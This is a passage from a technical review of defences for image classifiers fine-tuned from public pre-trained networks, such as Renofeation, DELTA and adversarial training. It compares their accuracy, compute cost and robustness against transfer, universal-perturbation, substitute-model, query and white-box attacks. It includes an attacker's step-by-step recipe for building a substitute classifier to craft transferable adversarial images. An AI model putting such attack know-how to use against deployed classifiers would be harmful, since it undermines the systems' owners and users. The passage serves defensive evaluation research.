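| 5% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 10% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| 50% | 52.2% | 59.4% | 69.3% | 78.9% |

Renofeation overtakes regularised adversarial training somewhere between 5% and 10%. Setting the two expected accuracies equal gives the exact point:

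q = (A₁ − A₂) / (A₁s₁ − A₂s₂)

The ratio divides the first classifier's accuracy lead on clean images by how much more accuracy it loses than the second when the attacker alters every image. The means for regularised adversarial training and Renofeation give 1.5 / (27.8 − 5.6), or about 7%.

Individual datasets can differ widely from the mean, however. Renofeation overtakes regularised adversarial training at about 9% on Stanford Dogs and about 60% on Oxford Flowers.

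On Dogs, both classifiers label about 77.4% of images correctly at the break-even point. For each point of clean accuracy that regularised adversarial training gains over Renofeation, it falls about ten points behind when the attacker alters every image. Switching to adversarial training hardly changes the decision on this dataset, because Renofeation overtakes undefended DELTA once the attacker alters between 8% and 9% of images.

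On Flowers, regularised adversarial training trails Renofeation under full attack by only about two thirds of its lead in clean accuracy. That lead is at most 4.41 points, because Renofeation already labels 95.59% of clean flower pictures correctly. Renofeation also loses very little accuracy under attack, so the break-even point of 60% implies that regularised adversarial training had an ASR of no more than about 10% on Flowers. Its mean ASR over five datasets was 33.4%, so its ASR on the other four must have averaged at least 39%.

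Plain fine-tuning already had a low ASR on Flowers, so adversarial training had much less vulnerability to remove. The break-even point is also less certain on Flowers than on Dogs, because it is the ratio of two small differences, and a second training run could easily shift either of them.

Few classifiers receive as many as one attacked image in eleven, let alone three in five. Regularised adversarial training is therefore the better choice on both datasets for most ordinary uses if all mistakes matter equally, but they seldom do in a system that someone has a reason to attack. If a mistake on an attacked image matters c times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even odds, q/(1 − q), are divided by c.

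| Cost of a mistake on an attacked image | Break-even on Dogs | Break-even on Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary mistake | 9% | 60% |
| 10 times as much | 1% | 13% |
| 100 times as much | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Expected accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can try several times and needs to succeed only once. If each altered photograph has an independent chance of success equal to the mean ASR, three photographs give a 70% chance of at least one success against regularised adversarial training and 19% against Renofeation. With ten, the chances rise to 98% and 51%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because the same weakness may affect the outcome of several, but even at an ASR of 7% a patient attacker is likely to succeed before long. Renofeation mainly makes each attempt less likely to succeed, which gives other protections, such as limits on failed attempts,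 more time to work.

### Auditing the "doubled" cost

Chin and colleagues describe adversarial training as doubling the computation needed for training. They ran it for 60,000 updates, twice DELTA's 30,000. But each update on altered images also takes more computation than an ordinary one, because the attack needs a forward and a backward pass for each of its steps.

This estimate is calculated from the number of updates, not from measured time. It assumes that half of the 60,000 batches were clean and half adversarial, which would explain why the run was twice as long as DELTA's. The clean half takes 30,000 pairs of forward and backward passes. Each adversarial batch takes three pairs for the attack and one for the update, so the adversarial half takes 120,000. The total is 150,000 pairs, five times as many as DELTA's.

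Renofeation also takes a lot of compute. It makes 90,000 updates and then another 30,000 for weight averaging, totalling 120,000 pairs of passes. That is four times DELTA's total and 80% of the estimate for adversarial training.

This count excludes the public model, which all four methods run forward on each batch to compute the features for the matching penalty. A developer could save those features once, at about 1.5 megabytes per image or 18 gigabytes for Stanford Dogs, but only if training always uses the same version of each image. Training normally crops and flips images at random, so the public model has to recompute the features each time.

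The count also treats an attack step as equal to a weight update. In the more detailed count that fitted Zhao and Bagchi's measured times, an ordinary update takes three units of work and an attack step takes two. The public model's forward pass adds one unit to each update.

| Run | Updates | Pairs of passes | Relative to DELTA | Units of work | Relative to DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELTA | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 120,000 | 1 |
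| Adversarial training, half the batches altered | 60,000 | 150,000 | 5 | 420,000 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial training, every batch altered | 60,000 | 240,000 | 8 | 600,000 | 5 |
| Renofeation | 120,000 | 120,000 | 4 | 480,000 | 4 |

By the finer estimate, adversarial training on half the batches takes slightly less compute than Renofeation, whereas counting pairs of passes gave the opposite order. Neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish a factor of 3.5 from a factor of 4. If every batch was adversarial, Renofeation took less compute by both estimates.

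Regularised adversarial training may take more computation than the plain version, because weight averaging usually needs extra updates. A separate averaging phase of 30,000 updates, with half the batches adversarial, would raise its total to 225,000 pairs of passes, or 630,000 units. That is 5.25 times DELTA's computation by the finer estimate, and about 30% more than Renofeation's. Averaging copies of the weights from the existing 60,000 updates would add almost no computation.

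"Double" would be about right if the altered training images had been made in advance. Altering all 12,000 training images in Stanford Dogs once, in batches of 64, would take about 188 passes per PGD step, or roughly 560 for all three steps, which is negligible over 60,000 updates. But images made in advance would not be updated as the classifier changed, so this would be a weaker form of adversarial training.

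For networks of this size, the differences in training time are manageable. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reached its best accuracy within 100 minutes on Birds and within 50 on Indoor. If an ordinary run takes 100 minutes, a run 3.5 times as long takes just under six hours and one 4 times as long takes 6 hours 40 minutes, so either can finish overnight. Training time matters more when a developer trains a much larger network, maintains classifiers for many tasks, or has to repeat the run many times to find good settings. The finished classifiers all take the same time to label a picture because each is a single ResNet-18 network.

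The computation each defence needs also depends on its training settings. With one attack step instead of three, adversarial training on half the batches would need 90,000 pairs of passes, fewer than Renofeation. Zhao and Bagchi have since shown that such single-step training can be stable when fine-tuning starts from adversarially pre-trained weights, but their result does not cover the ordinary ImageNet weights used here. Renofeation could also make fewer updates, if a shorter run did not reduce its accuracy too much.

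### Renofeation with a quarter of the updates

Zhang and colleagues tested Renofeation alongside their own defence, ReMoS, which resets part of the pre-trained network. They used the same five datasets, with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and trained every method for 30,000 updates. Chin and colleagues had trained DELTA for the same number of updates, but Renofeation for four times as many.

Under these conditions, Renofeation and DELTA-R were more accurate than re-training but less accurate than plain fine-tuning. In the original ResNet-18 experiments, Renofeation had matched fine-tuning, with mean clean accuracies of 81.7% and 81.6%. The tie between Renofeation and plain adversarial training may likewise depend on the longer run.

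Re-training, which uses no help from the public model, also did much worse in the equal-length test. It reached 58% of fine-tuning's accuracy on average, compared with about 83% in the original ResNet-18 experiments (67.9% against 81.6%). Feature matching cannot explain this drop, so the shorter run or the other settings must have hurt randomly initialised networks in general. Fine-tuning also improved much faster than re-training in the equal-length test, as expected of a network that begins with useful features.

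The learning rate also changed. Zhang and colleagues trained Renofeation and DELTA-R at a rate of 0.1, ten times the rate that Chin and colleagues used for the main part of training. A higher rate makes each update larger, which can make up for some of the missing updates but can also stop a network from settling on a good solution. The experiment therefore shows that a much shorter run with these settings fails to match fine-tuning, but not how many updates Renofeation needs or whether another learning rate would have closed the gap.

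Both methods did worse on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18, unlike in Chin and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small datasets make it harder to train a complex network from random weights.

Giving each method the same number of updates is a reasonable test for a developer with a fixed schedule, but the methods then use different amounts of computation. A comparison with equal computation would give adversarial training 30,000 updates with PGD-3 on every batch and Renofeation its full 120,000, since each would need 120,000 pairs of passes. If only half the batches were adversarial, adversarial training could make 48,000 updates with the same number of passes.

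The second team's experiment confirmed the vulnerability. The attack misled ordinary fine-tuned classifiers more than half the time in eight of the ten combinations of network and dataset, and it misled DELTA classifiers more than 75% of the time on ResNet-18. It misled re-trained classifiers least often, which confirmed the effect of using a fully independent network. However, the team found a larger loss of clean accuracy with Renofeation.

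*ReMoS-artifact* (Zhang, 2022) is an archive for reproducing the accuracy and attack results on all five datasets, so others can build on this test. A longer Renofeation run in the same code would show how much of the lost accuracy comes back. The experiment would also need an adversarial training arm, which Zhang and colleagues did not include. They considered the method ineffective, and difficult for developers with little data.

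### Was the adversarial training strong enough?

The 54.7% ASR of plain adversarial training is surprisingly high for an attacker who never sees the classifier. Adversarial images made on an ordinarily trained copy had an ASR of only about 1.5% against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Their network did not inherit weights from the attacker's network and was trained on far more images, and the perturbation budget was 8 levels. These differences make the same figure unlikely here, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about the attack used in training.

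The adversarial training was probably mild, since it gave little protection and lowered clean accuracy only slightly. Plain adversarial training was 1.3 points less accurate than DELTA on clean images, whereas Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues found losses of at least 10% on Swin and ViT models when they trained from ordinary weights at a budget of 4 levels. Part of the difference could come from the network, the matching penalty or the clean batches that Chin and colleagues may have mixed in.

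One possible cause is that the training attack took only three steps, while the attacker took 40. Starting from the original image, three steps can reach the edge of a budget of 0.1 only if each changes a pixel value by at least 0.033, or 8.5 levels on a 0–255 scale. With steps of 0.01, the training attack would change no value by more than 0.03, so the attacker could change the image more than three times as much. Starting from a random point within the budget would allow larger changes in training, but three steps would still be few for finding a harmful combination of changes.

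Chin and colleagues do not state the budget for the attack used in training, which makes the result harder to interpret. A high ASR is unsurprising if the training budget was much smaller than the attacker's, but it is much stronger evidence against adversarial training if the two were equal. The two versions of the paper also give different budgets for the attacker, so even a stated training budget would have been difficult to compare with the attacker's.

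It is also unclear whether the training images came from attacks on the classifier or on the public model. Proper adversarial training attacks the classifier as it changes during training. Images made on the public model would instead prepare the classifier for one particular source of attacks. That might be a sensible defence against an attacker who has only the public model, and it could take little compute. But if Chin and colleagues trained the classifier on the same kind of images they later used against it, an ASR of 54.7% would be even more surprising, unless the training attack was much smaller or aimed at different neurons.

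The matching penalty may also have worked against adversarial training, depending on which image the public model received. Suppose a feature in the public model has the value 3 on a clean photograph and 8 on the altered copy. If both networks receive the altered copy, the penalty pulls the new classifier's feature towards 8, the response the attacker wants. If the public model receives the clean photograph and the classifier receives the altered copy, the penalty pulls the feature towards 3 and helps to make it stable.

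*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) later introduced Gen-AF, a form of adversarial fine-tuning for publicly available feature extractors, with a penalty meant to address this problem. Gen-AF builds a graph of how altered and clean images relate to each other in the feature space and penalises differences, to keep what the extractor has learned. It also trains the extractor and the classifier on top with separate optimisers, and gives the extractor a small learning rate so that its features change little.

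*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, which studies the same kind of attacker, reports that Gen-AF raised accuracy on attacked images from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. If every image misclassified when clean was also misclassified under attack, the ASR fell from about 57% to about 9%. These results are not directly comparable with those of Chin and colleagues, because the datasets and the attack differ. They do suggest that adversarial fine-tuning can bring the ASR down to nearly the level that Renofeation reached, but with ten times the loss of clean accuracy that plain adversarial training had in Chin and colleagues' experiment. By the break-even formula, Gen-AF is more accurate overall than the undefended classifier only when the attacker has altered more than about a third of the images.

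The adversarially trained classifiers also started from ordinary ImageNet weights, while Renofeation started from random ones. The experiment was meant to test this difference, but its result is limited to one kind of pre-trained model. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) reports that initialization can matter even when the feature extractor is already robust. RoLI, which first trains the linear layer adversarially, raised average robustness by 3.88% and clean accuracy by 2.44% compared with a random linear layer. Full fine-tuning from this initialization averaged 84.01% clean accuracy and 46.25% robustness over five datasets. A comparison that started from robust public weights might have favoured adversarial training considerably more, though the attacker would then have had those weights too.

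Chin and colleagues also never combined adversarial training with random starting weights. The table gives mean clean accuracy and mean ASR for the combinations with feature matching on ResNet-18.

| Start and additions | Without adversarial images | With adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | 83.0% / 74.3% | 81.7% / 54.7% |
| Pre-trained weights, dropout and averaging | no joint result | 83.2% / 33.4% |
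| Random weights | 81.7% / 31.8% | no result |
| Random weights, dropout and averaging | 81.7% / 6.9% | no result |

Because the lower right of the table is empty, the experiment cannot show whether the two defences add to each other. Adversarial training lowered DELTA's ASR by about 20 points, but this is weak evidence of what it would do for Renofeation. Renofeation's ASR is already below 7%, so adversarial training could hardly matter against this attacker. It could matter a great deal against an attacker who has the private weights, because starting from random weights does not by itself make a network stable.

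Such a combination might also fail to train. The datasets have between 2,040 and 12,000 training images, and a network with random weights would have to learn the task, imitate the public features and resist the attack all at once. Ngnawé and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning could delay learning for 30 epochs even when the network began with useful features. Their fine-tuning schedule starts with clean images and raises the budget later, and doing the same in Renofeation might avoid that delay.

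## When the attacker knows more or uses another attack

Chin and colleagues measured Renofeation's mean attack success rate of 6.87% on ResNet-18 with a single attack, which raises the first of the 512 values in the public model's penultimate layer for every photograph and dataset. An attacker with the same knowledge could choose another neuron, another layer or another method. A more determined attacker could train a copy of the private classifier, send queries to the original, or steal its weights. Chin and colleagues did not test Renofeation or adversarial training against any of these attackers, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other classifiers.

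### Other attacks on the same public model

An attacker needs no extra knowledge to change the neuron, and some neurons affect the labels more than others. Rezaei and Liu's original procedure moves to another neuron whenever an image fails. Testing all 512 neurons would show how much the attack's low success rate against Renofeation depends on the choice of neuron.

Ban and Dong, in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, attack the other end of the network. They look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker can add to any photograph. Their pattern δ makes the output of the first layer, f₁, as large as possible on average over ImageNet photographs x:

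max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of E[ ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² ]

They chose the first layer because fine-tuning changes the early layers least. Training on cars or birds changes these layers little because they detect edges and textures, which all photographs contain. The enlarged activations then mask the features that later layers use.

The attack that works best on the public model does not always work best on classifiers built from it. An attack that pushes photographs across the nearest class boundaries succeeded on 95% of ImageNet photographs with a public ResNet-101, but on only 59% of photographs after fine-tuning. The first-layer attack succeeded on 37% before fine-tuning and 67% after. Ban and Dong explain the reversal by comparing the gradients that different photographs produce, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 for the first-layer attack and close to zero for the boundary attack. A direction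 that works on nearly all ImageNet photographs is more likely to work on photographs from another collection.

They also include images of pure noise, with varying brightness and contrast, so that the pattern does not depend too much on ImageNet's colours. The table gives mean results over ten fine-tuning datasets at a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255.

| Public model | First-layer attack with noise images | Best rival attack |
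|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 72.20% | 59.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.80% | 69.28% |
| ViT | 95.30% | 77.69% |

These percentages count every error on the test set, including those the classifier would make without an attack. If a classifier has 80% clean accuracy and its error rate rises to 72.20%, it has lost about 65% of its correct answers. That 65% is the figure to compare with Chin and colleagues' success rates. Error rates also varied widely between datasets. For ResNet-101, the error rate was 94.99% on pets but only 11.40% on house numbers.

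Longer fine-tuning made a classifier more vulnerable to attack on STL10, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals. After five epochs, its accuracy was 95.38% on clean images and 55.02% under attack. By epoch 19, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%. More training normally moves the weights further from those of the public model, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance from the public model protects a classifier.

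### Textures, patches and hidden neurons

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, assume that the attacker does not know the pre-training data either. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a small generator network that turns a fixed block of noise into one universal pattern. The generator's loss has three parts:

- a term that pushes the features of an altered image away from those of the original,
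- a term, with five times the weight of the others, that rewards changes to fine textures,
- a term that keeps the total change small.

AdvEncoder's texture term makes up for the lack of class labels. Without labels, the attacker cannot tell whether a change in the features moves an image across a class boundary or only within its class. Fine-tuning also shifts the boundaries, so an image that has barely left its class may end up back inside it. AdvEncoder pushes altered images so far that they form their own cluster, away from all ordinary photographs.

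Zhou and colleagues attacked 14 ResNet-18 feature extractors pre-trained on ImageNet. With a budget of 10 levels, the mean success rate ranged from 67% to 83% across extractors. A patch covering 3% of the image in the bottom right corner succeeded 91% to 95% of the time. Most of the classifiers built on these extractors seem to have kept the public extractor unchanged, because Zhou and colleagues test full fine-tuning separately as a defence. They report that the attack remained highly effective after they fully fine-tuned one extractor on each of four datasets.

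Adversarial training of the extractor on ImageNet made the perturbation slightly less effective, but a larger perturbation overcame this defence. The patch remained just as effective. A patch can change a few pixels by any amount, while the usual form of adversarial training prepares a network for small changes to every pixel. Adversarial fine-tuning on the private task might help more, but it still wouldn't prepare the network for patches unless the developer also trained on them.

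Which universal attack is stronger depends on what the attacker knows. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on STL10, AdvEncoder succeeded 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 25% to 54% for the versions of Ban and Dong's attack. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* found Ban and Dong's attack strongest when the attacker had full knowledge of the pre-training, and AdvEncoder strongest when the attacker had partial knowledge. ImageNet is public, so an attacker can often have full knowledge.

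The best layer to attack also varies. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), which studies public vision transformers, attacked layer 1 of a model pre-trained by one method and layer 8 of models pre-trained by two others. A pre-trained model and the private model fine-tuned from it had more similar representations of altered images than of clean ones, so the attack apparently exploited weaknesses that fine-tuning did not remove.

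Zhang and colleagues, in their ReMoS work, borrowed another set of attacks from software testing. Testers try to run as many lines of a program as possible, and these attacks are similarly designed to activate as many neurons as possible throughout the network. They fooled fine-tuned classifiers 51.92% of the time on average, compared with 75.50% for the attack on the penultimate layer. Later layers can correct some of the disturbance in the middle of a network, but only the linear layer follows the penultimate one. The gap may be smaller, since a summary elsewhere in the paper gives 52.58% and 58.01%.

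Training from random weights probably helps against more than one of these attacks. In an independent study of ImageNet pre-training, Zhang and colleagues made universal perturbations on the pre-trained model and added them to images for other tasks. The perturbations clearly lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers but barely affected classifiers trained from random weights.

The attack's effect on Renofeation is harder to predict than its effect on plain re-training. Renofeation's first layer starts from random weights, which should weaken an attack designed for the public model's first layer. But the matching penalty also applies at the end of the first stage, where it pushes the early features towards the public model's.

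### A substitute trained with the same recipe

An attacker who knows the task can build a substitute for the private classifier without any access to it:

1. Download the public model and collect photographs for the same task.
2. Train a classifier on them using the developer's likely method, such as Renofeation or adversarial fine-tuning.
3. Run ordinary PGD on the substitute, using the correct labels, and submit the altered photographs to the private classifier.

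Different random weights may offer little protection here, because attacks transferred well between Gupta and colleagues' networks, which differed only in random seed. Two Renofeation classifiers for the same task would also learn to match the same public features. An attacker could also train several substitutes and average their gradients, which would favour weaknesses the substitutes share. The success rate against Renofeation would probably be well above 7%, though the evidence does not show by how much.

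*Smart App Attack* (2022), a study of image classifiers in Android apps, indicates how much an attacker can gain by using more than the public pre-trained model. On classifiers for Oxford Flowers, its attack succeeded at least 2.33 times as often as one that used only the pre-trained model. The weaker attack relied on the boundaries between the pre-trained model's classes, which have little to do with kinds of flower. The gain might be smaller over an attack that targeted the model's features instead.

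The attacker can also train the substitute adversarially. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (December 2025) reported in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained networks make better substitutes than ordinary ones. They adversarially trained 36 network designs on ImageNet with a budget of 2 levels, then used four small designs to attack eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages gradients over versions of the image from black to full brightness. Its budget was 16 levels. The table gives the mean accuracy of the networks under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

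| Network used to make the altered images | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training helped against attack images made with ordinary networks, but it left the target more vulnerable than an ordinary network to those made with other adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the networks use. In a photograph of an ostrich, their adversarially trained DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Different networks are more likely to share features such as a head or legs than a particular response to feather texture, so an attack on those shared features transfers more easily.

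The attack budget was eight times the training budget, which makes adversarial training look worse than a test within the budget would. A white-box attack of only 5 levels already reduced the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 to 8.14% accuracy. But Mądry and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 within the training budget, where images made on an adversarially trained copy did far more damage than images made on an ordinary one.

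The finding matters most to developers who publish adversarially trained weights and to those who build on them. Attackers can use published weights to attack other people's classifiers more effectively, including ordinary ones. A developer who fine-tunes from such weights gives the attacker a closely related substitute, although robust starting weights can also make adversarial fine-tuning much more effective. A developer who keeps an adversarially trained classifier private does not increase the risk to others, but an attacker may still train a similar network. For a Renofeation classifier, the closest comparison is the column for ordinary targets, where the difference was only about six points. All the networks in the study classified ImageNet images, so the effect on a private task could be larger or smaller.

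### An attacker who can send queries

An attacker who can read the classifier's scores can estimate its gradient from queries alone, as ZOO does. The estimate does not depend on the public model, so making the classifier differ from that model, as Renofeation does, offers no protection. The attacker can still use the public model or a substitute to make a first version of the altered image, then improve it with queries. This takes less work than starting from an unaltered photograph if the first version comes close to changing the label.

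An attacker who sees only the final label can still prepare images on several substitute models, submit them all, and keep the ones that work. A developer can make query-based attacks harder by limiting submissions or hiding the scores, but those measures work however the classifier was trained.

Adversarial training still helps here because its protection does not depend on which network the attacker uses. A white-box attacker could make any change that a query-based attacker can find, so accuracy under the strongest possible white-box attack is a lower limit on accuracy under any other attack with the same budget.

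### An attacker who has the private weights

In their study of ImageNet pre-training, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to ResNet-18 classifiers. They compared fine-tuned classifiers with ones trained from random weights and attacked both with 10-step PGD. They do not state the scale of their budgets of 0.5 and 2, but it is probably levels out of 255, since a budget of 2 would be meaningless for colours between 0 and 1. They also used AutoAttack, the set of four attacks described earlier, one of which uses only the classifier's scores. The table gives the accuracy for each case.

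| Dataset and starting weights | Clean | PGD, 0.5 | PGD, 2 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, random | 60.62% | 40.23% | 5.45% | 5.61% |
| Pets, pre-trained | 89.78% | 15.7% | 0.00% | 1.04% |
| Flowers, random | 61.29% | 55.96% | 39.31% | 3.48% |
| Flowers, pre-trained | 91.98% | 27.86% | 0.24% | 11.35% |
| Cars, random | 74.54% | 53.61% | 6.90% | 3.46% |
| Cars, pre-trained | 81.25% | 18.57% | 0.00% | 2.46% |
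| CIFAR-10, random | 95.44% | 57.33% | 1.14% | 18.61% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 95.54% | 1.34% | 0.00% | 0.41% |

The classifiers that started from random weights were much more robust than the fine-tuned ones under PGD with the smaller budget. On Pets, they kept about two thirds of their correct answers, while the fine-tuned ones kept about a sixth. At a budget of 2, most of this advantage was gone. The main exceptions were Flowers and an artificial dataset of printed letters, on which the classifier trained from random weights still had 95.73% accuracy.

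Even at the smaller budget, AutoAttack found many harmful changes that PGD had missed. On Pets, it reduced the accuracy of the classifier trained from random weights to 5.61%, compared with 40.23% under PGD. On Flowers, it reduced the accuracy of the equivalent classifier to 3.48% at a budget of 0.5, whereas PGD had left 39.31% at a budget four times as large. The fine-tuned Flowers classifier kept 11.35%, which reversed the ranking. Only the letter classifier withstood AutoAttack, with an accuracy of 99.69%.

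Chin and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 3.00% against re-training on Flowers. In the white-box test on the same dataset, AutoAttack removed about 94% of the correct answers with a much smaller budget, changes of half a level. The two teams trained their networks differently, but that cannot plausibly explain the gap. Re-training protected the classifier in Chin and colleagues' test because the attacker was using the wrong network.

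Zhang and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers with the same PGD attack at a budget of 0.5. Adversarial fine-tuning from ordinary weights gave 90.55% clean accuracy and 71.93% under attack on Flowers, but only 40.28% and 31.56% on Pets. Robust pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning did far better on Pets, with 86.02% clean accuracy and 75.44% under attack. Zhang and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for these classifiers, so the accuracies under attack may be too high.

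### Why a different network can still be unstable

A classifier can resist an attack made on another network and still be easy to fool directly. Let g be the gradient of the correct class's lead over the runner-up with respect to the pixels. An attacker who knows g can reduce the lead by about ε‖g‖₁ by moving every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in g.

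An attacker with a different network has to guess the directions. If all the entries of g are the same size and the attacker guesses a share a of them correctly, the lead falls by only

(2a − 1) × ε‖g‖₁

Suppose the lead is 2 points and each of the 150,528 pixel values in a photograph has an entry of size 0.01. The attacker then needs the following budget to change the label.

| Directions guessed correctly | Budget needed, in levels out of 255 |
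|---|---|
| 100% | 0.34 |
| 60% | 1.7 |
| 55% | 3.4 |
| 51% | 17 |

At 50%, the harmful and helpful changes cancel out on average. A classifier can therefore withstand changes of 10 levels from an attacker with a poor substitute, yet be fooled by changes of a third of a level from an attacker who has the weights. The calculation treats the network as linear, which is close enough for small changes.

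Training from random weights mainly lowers a. Adversarial training makes ‖g‖₁ smaller relative to the lead, which raises the budget needed in every row of the table. This is why it can still protect the classifier after secrecy is lost.

A random start can also affect stability, as the white-box results on letters show. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the features of letter images responded to small pixel changes. The average response was 367.4 for features learned on ImageNet and 32.9 for features learned on the letters. The letter classifier was stable because it had learned simple shapes from 1,000 images per letter. A developer with a few thousand photographs of dogs or birds is unlikely to get the same benefit. Renofeation may benefit even less than re-training, because it learns to reproduce ImageNet features.

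### Adaptive evaluation and the stated threat model

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers came to insist on testing against adaptive attacks after a series of defences that worked by hiding the gradient. Awad and colleagues recount that these defences gave a false sense of security, because they did not make the networks more robust and attackers could get around them. An attack designed for an undefended classifier may fail against a defended one only because it uses the wrong gradients.

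Even a white-box test needs checking. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush tested three networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights across a wide range of attack budgets. On CIFAR-10, their DenseNet's accuracy fell as low as 17.60% under PGD and 17.24% under random noise. PGD should do far more damage than noise, so the attack was probably not working properly. Comparing an attack with random noise, increasing its budget, and trying a second kind of attack can all expose this problem.

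An adaptive attacker would assume that a model defended with Renofeation was trained with random initialisation, feature matching, dropout and weight averaging, and would train substitute models the same way. The attacker could also try many neurons in the public model and keep those whose effects carry over to the substitutes.

A defence against the easiest and most likely attack can be worth having even if it fails against an attacker who has the fine-tuned model's weights. Chin and colleagues claim to improve robustness only under their stated threat model, and explain that Renofeation beats adversarial training because it uses the knowledge that the attack comes from the pre-trained model. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption for ReMoS, arguing that developers usually protect their private models and let users see only the outputs. Judging defences only by white-box accuracy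 would hide the large difference between Renofeation and DELTA against an attacker who has only the public model.

The reply works well for white-box and query attacks, which need access that the stated attacker doesn't have. It works less well for other attacks on the public model and for attacks that use a substitute classifier. To train a substitute, the attacker needs no access to the private classifier, only public weights, a published training method and photographs of the same kind of thing. These photographs are easy to find for tasks such as recognising dog breeds. Keeping the training data private would help more for a specialised task, such as spotting faults in a factory's own products.

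The missing test for Renofeation would take fairly little work. A researcher could use Chin and colleagues' public code to train two classifiers with different random seeds, run PGD on one, and count the new errors the resulting images cause in the other. Repeating the test with a second pair, trained on separate halves of the dataset, would show how much the attacker gains from having the developer's own images.

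## Defences that combine the two or reset part of the network

Some defences combine ideas from adversarial training and Renofeation, while others keep most of the pre-trained weights and reset only those unnecessary for the new task. Their published results are hard to rank because researchers tested them against different attackers.

### Staying close to a robust public model

Renofeation loosens the match with the public model because that model is easy to fool. If the public model has been adversarially trained, a close match may be an advantage. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) examines how much robustness a new classifier can inherit this way.

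One group of researchers began with adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last few blocks to random weights, and trained those blocks on ordinary images. Accuracy under a 20-step white-box PGD attack held up when they retrained only the last few blocks, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more. They concluded that a robust network is stable mainly because of its feature extractor.

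Next, they moved robust extractors to new tasks. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet in the ordinary way and another with the free adversarial training described earlier. They then froze both extractors and trained a new linear layer for each on ordinary images. The attack had a budget of 5 levels.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | CIFAR-100, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet extractor, frozen | 90.5% / 0.0% | 72.8% / 0.1% |
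| Robust ImageNet extractor, frozen | 88.3% / 22.7% | 68.9% / 15.2% |
| Adversarial training on the new task from random weights | 82.0% / 53.1% | 59.9% / 29.5% |

The frozen robust extractor gave some protection against an attacker with full access, although the developer ran no attack steps. Adversarial training on the new task roughly doubled accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 9 points.

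When the new dataset had very few CIFAR-100 images per class, the frozen robust extractor did better than adversarial fine-tuning from the same robust weights, both on clean images and under attack. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust. Adversarial fine-tuning also took about three times as much computation, with three attack steps per update.

Freezing the extractor limits how well it can adapt, but training all the weights on ordinary images makes the network lose its robust features. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used a method from lifelong learning, which studies how networks can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. They trained the whole network on the new task, with a penalty that kept its features near those of the robust source. This applies DELTA's idea to a robust public model. In one test, the method improved the clean accuracy of a robust CIFAR-100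 network by about 2% and preserved its robustness.

### Why closeness can help or harm

A simple inequality reconciles this result with Renofeation. Let φ₀(x) be the public model's features for an image x, and φ(x) the private classifier's. Suppose the two differ by at most d on every image, altered or not. If an attacker's change δ moves the public features by a distance m, then it moves the private features by a distance between m − 2d and m + 2d:

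m − 2d ≤ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ m + 2d

If d = 0.5, an attack that moves an ordinary public model's features by 10 units must move the private features by at least 9. If no allowed change moves a robust public model's features by more than 1 unit, none can move the private features by more than 2. The private classifier therefore inherits the public model's fragility or stability.

The matching penalty does not guarantee that the classifier's features will stay close to the robust model's on altered images. Inherited weights probably help, since a network that has barely changed will respond to altered images much as it did before. A classifier trained from random weights to match a robust model would not have this advantage. It might still become somewhat stable, as Ojha and colleagues' networks gained some tolerance of recolouring through imitation, but neither Shafahi and colleagues' experiments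 with frozen extractors nor Chin and colleagues' experiments test matching a robust model from random weights.

### How many layers to change

In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of fine-tuning more than the linear layer but less than the whole network. They adversarially trained one network on CIFAR-100 and another on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned them on clean images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They unfroze the networks block by block, starting from the end, and tested each version with 100 steps of white-box PGD at a budget of 8 levels.

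Fine-tuning more blocks kept raising clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack rose only briefly before falling to almost nothing. It rose at first because the classifier got more clean images right, which left more answers that could stay correct under attack. For example, if clean accuracy rises from 60% to 75% while the attack success rate stays at 60%, accuracy under attack rises from 24% to 30%, even though the classifier is no more stable. Once fine-tuning reaches the earlier blocks, the attack success rate climbs enough to outweigh the gain from higher clean accuracy.

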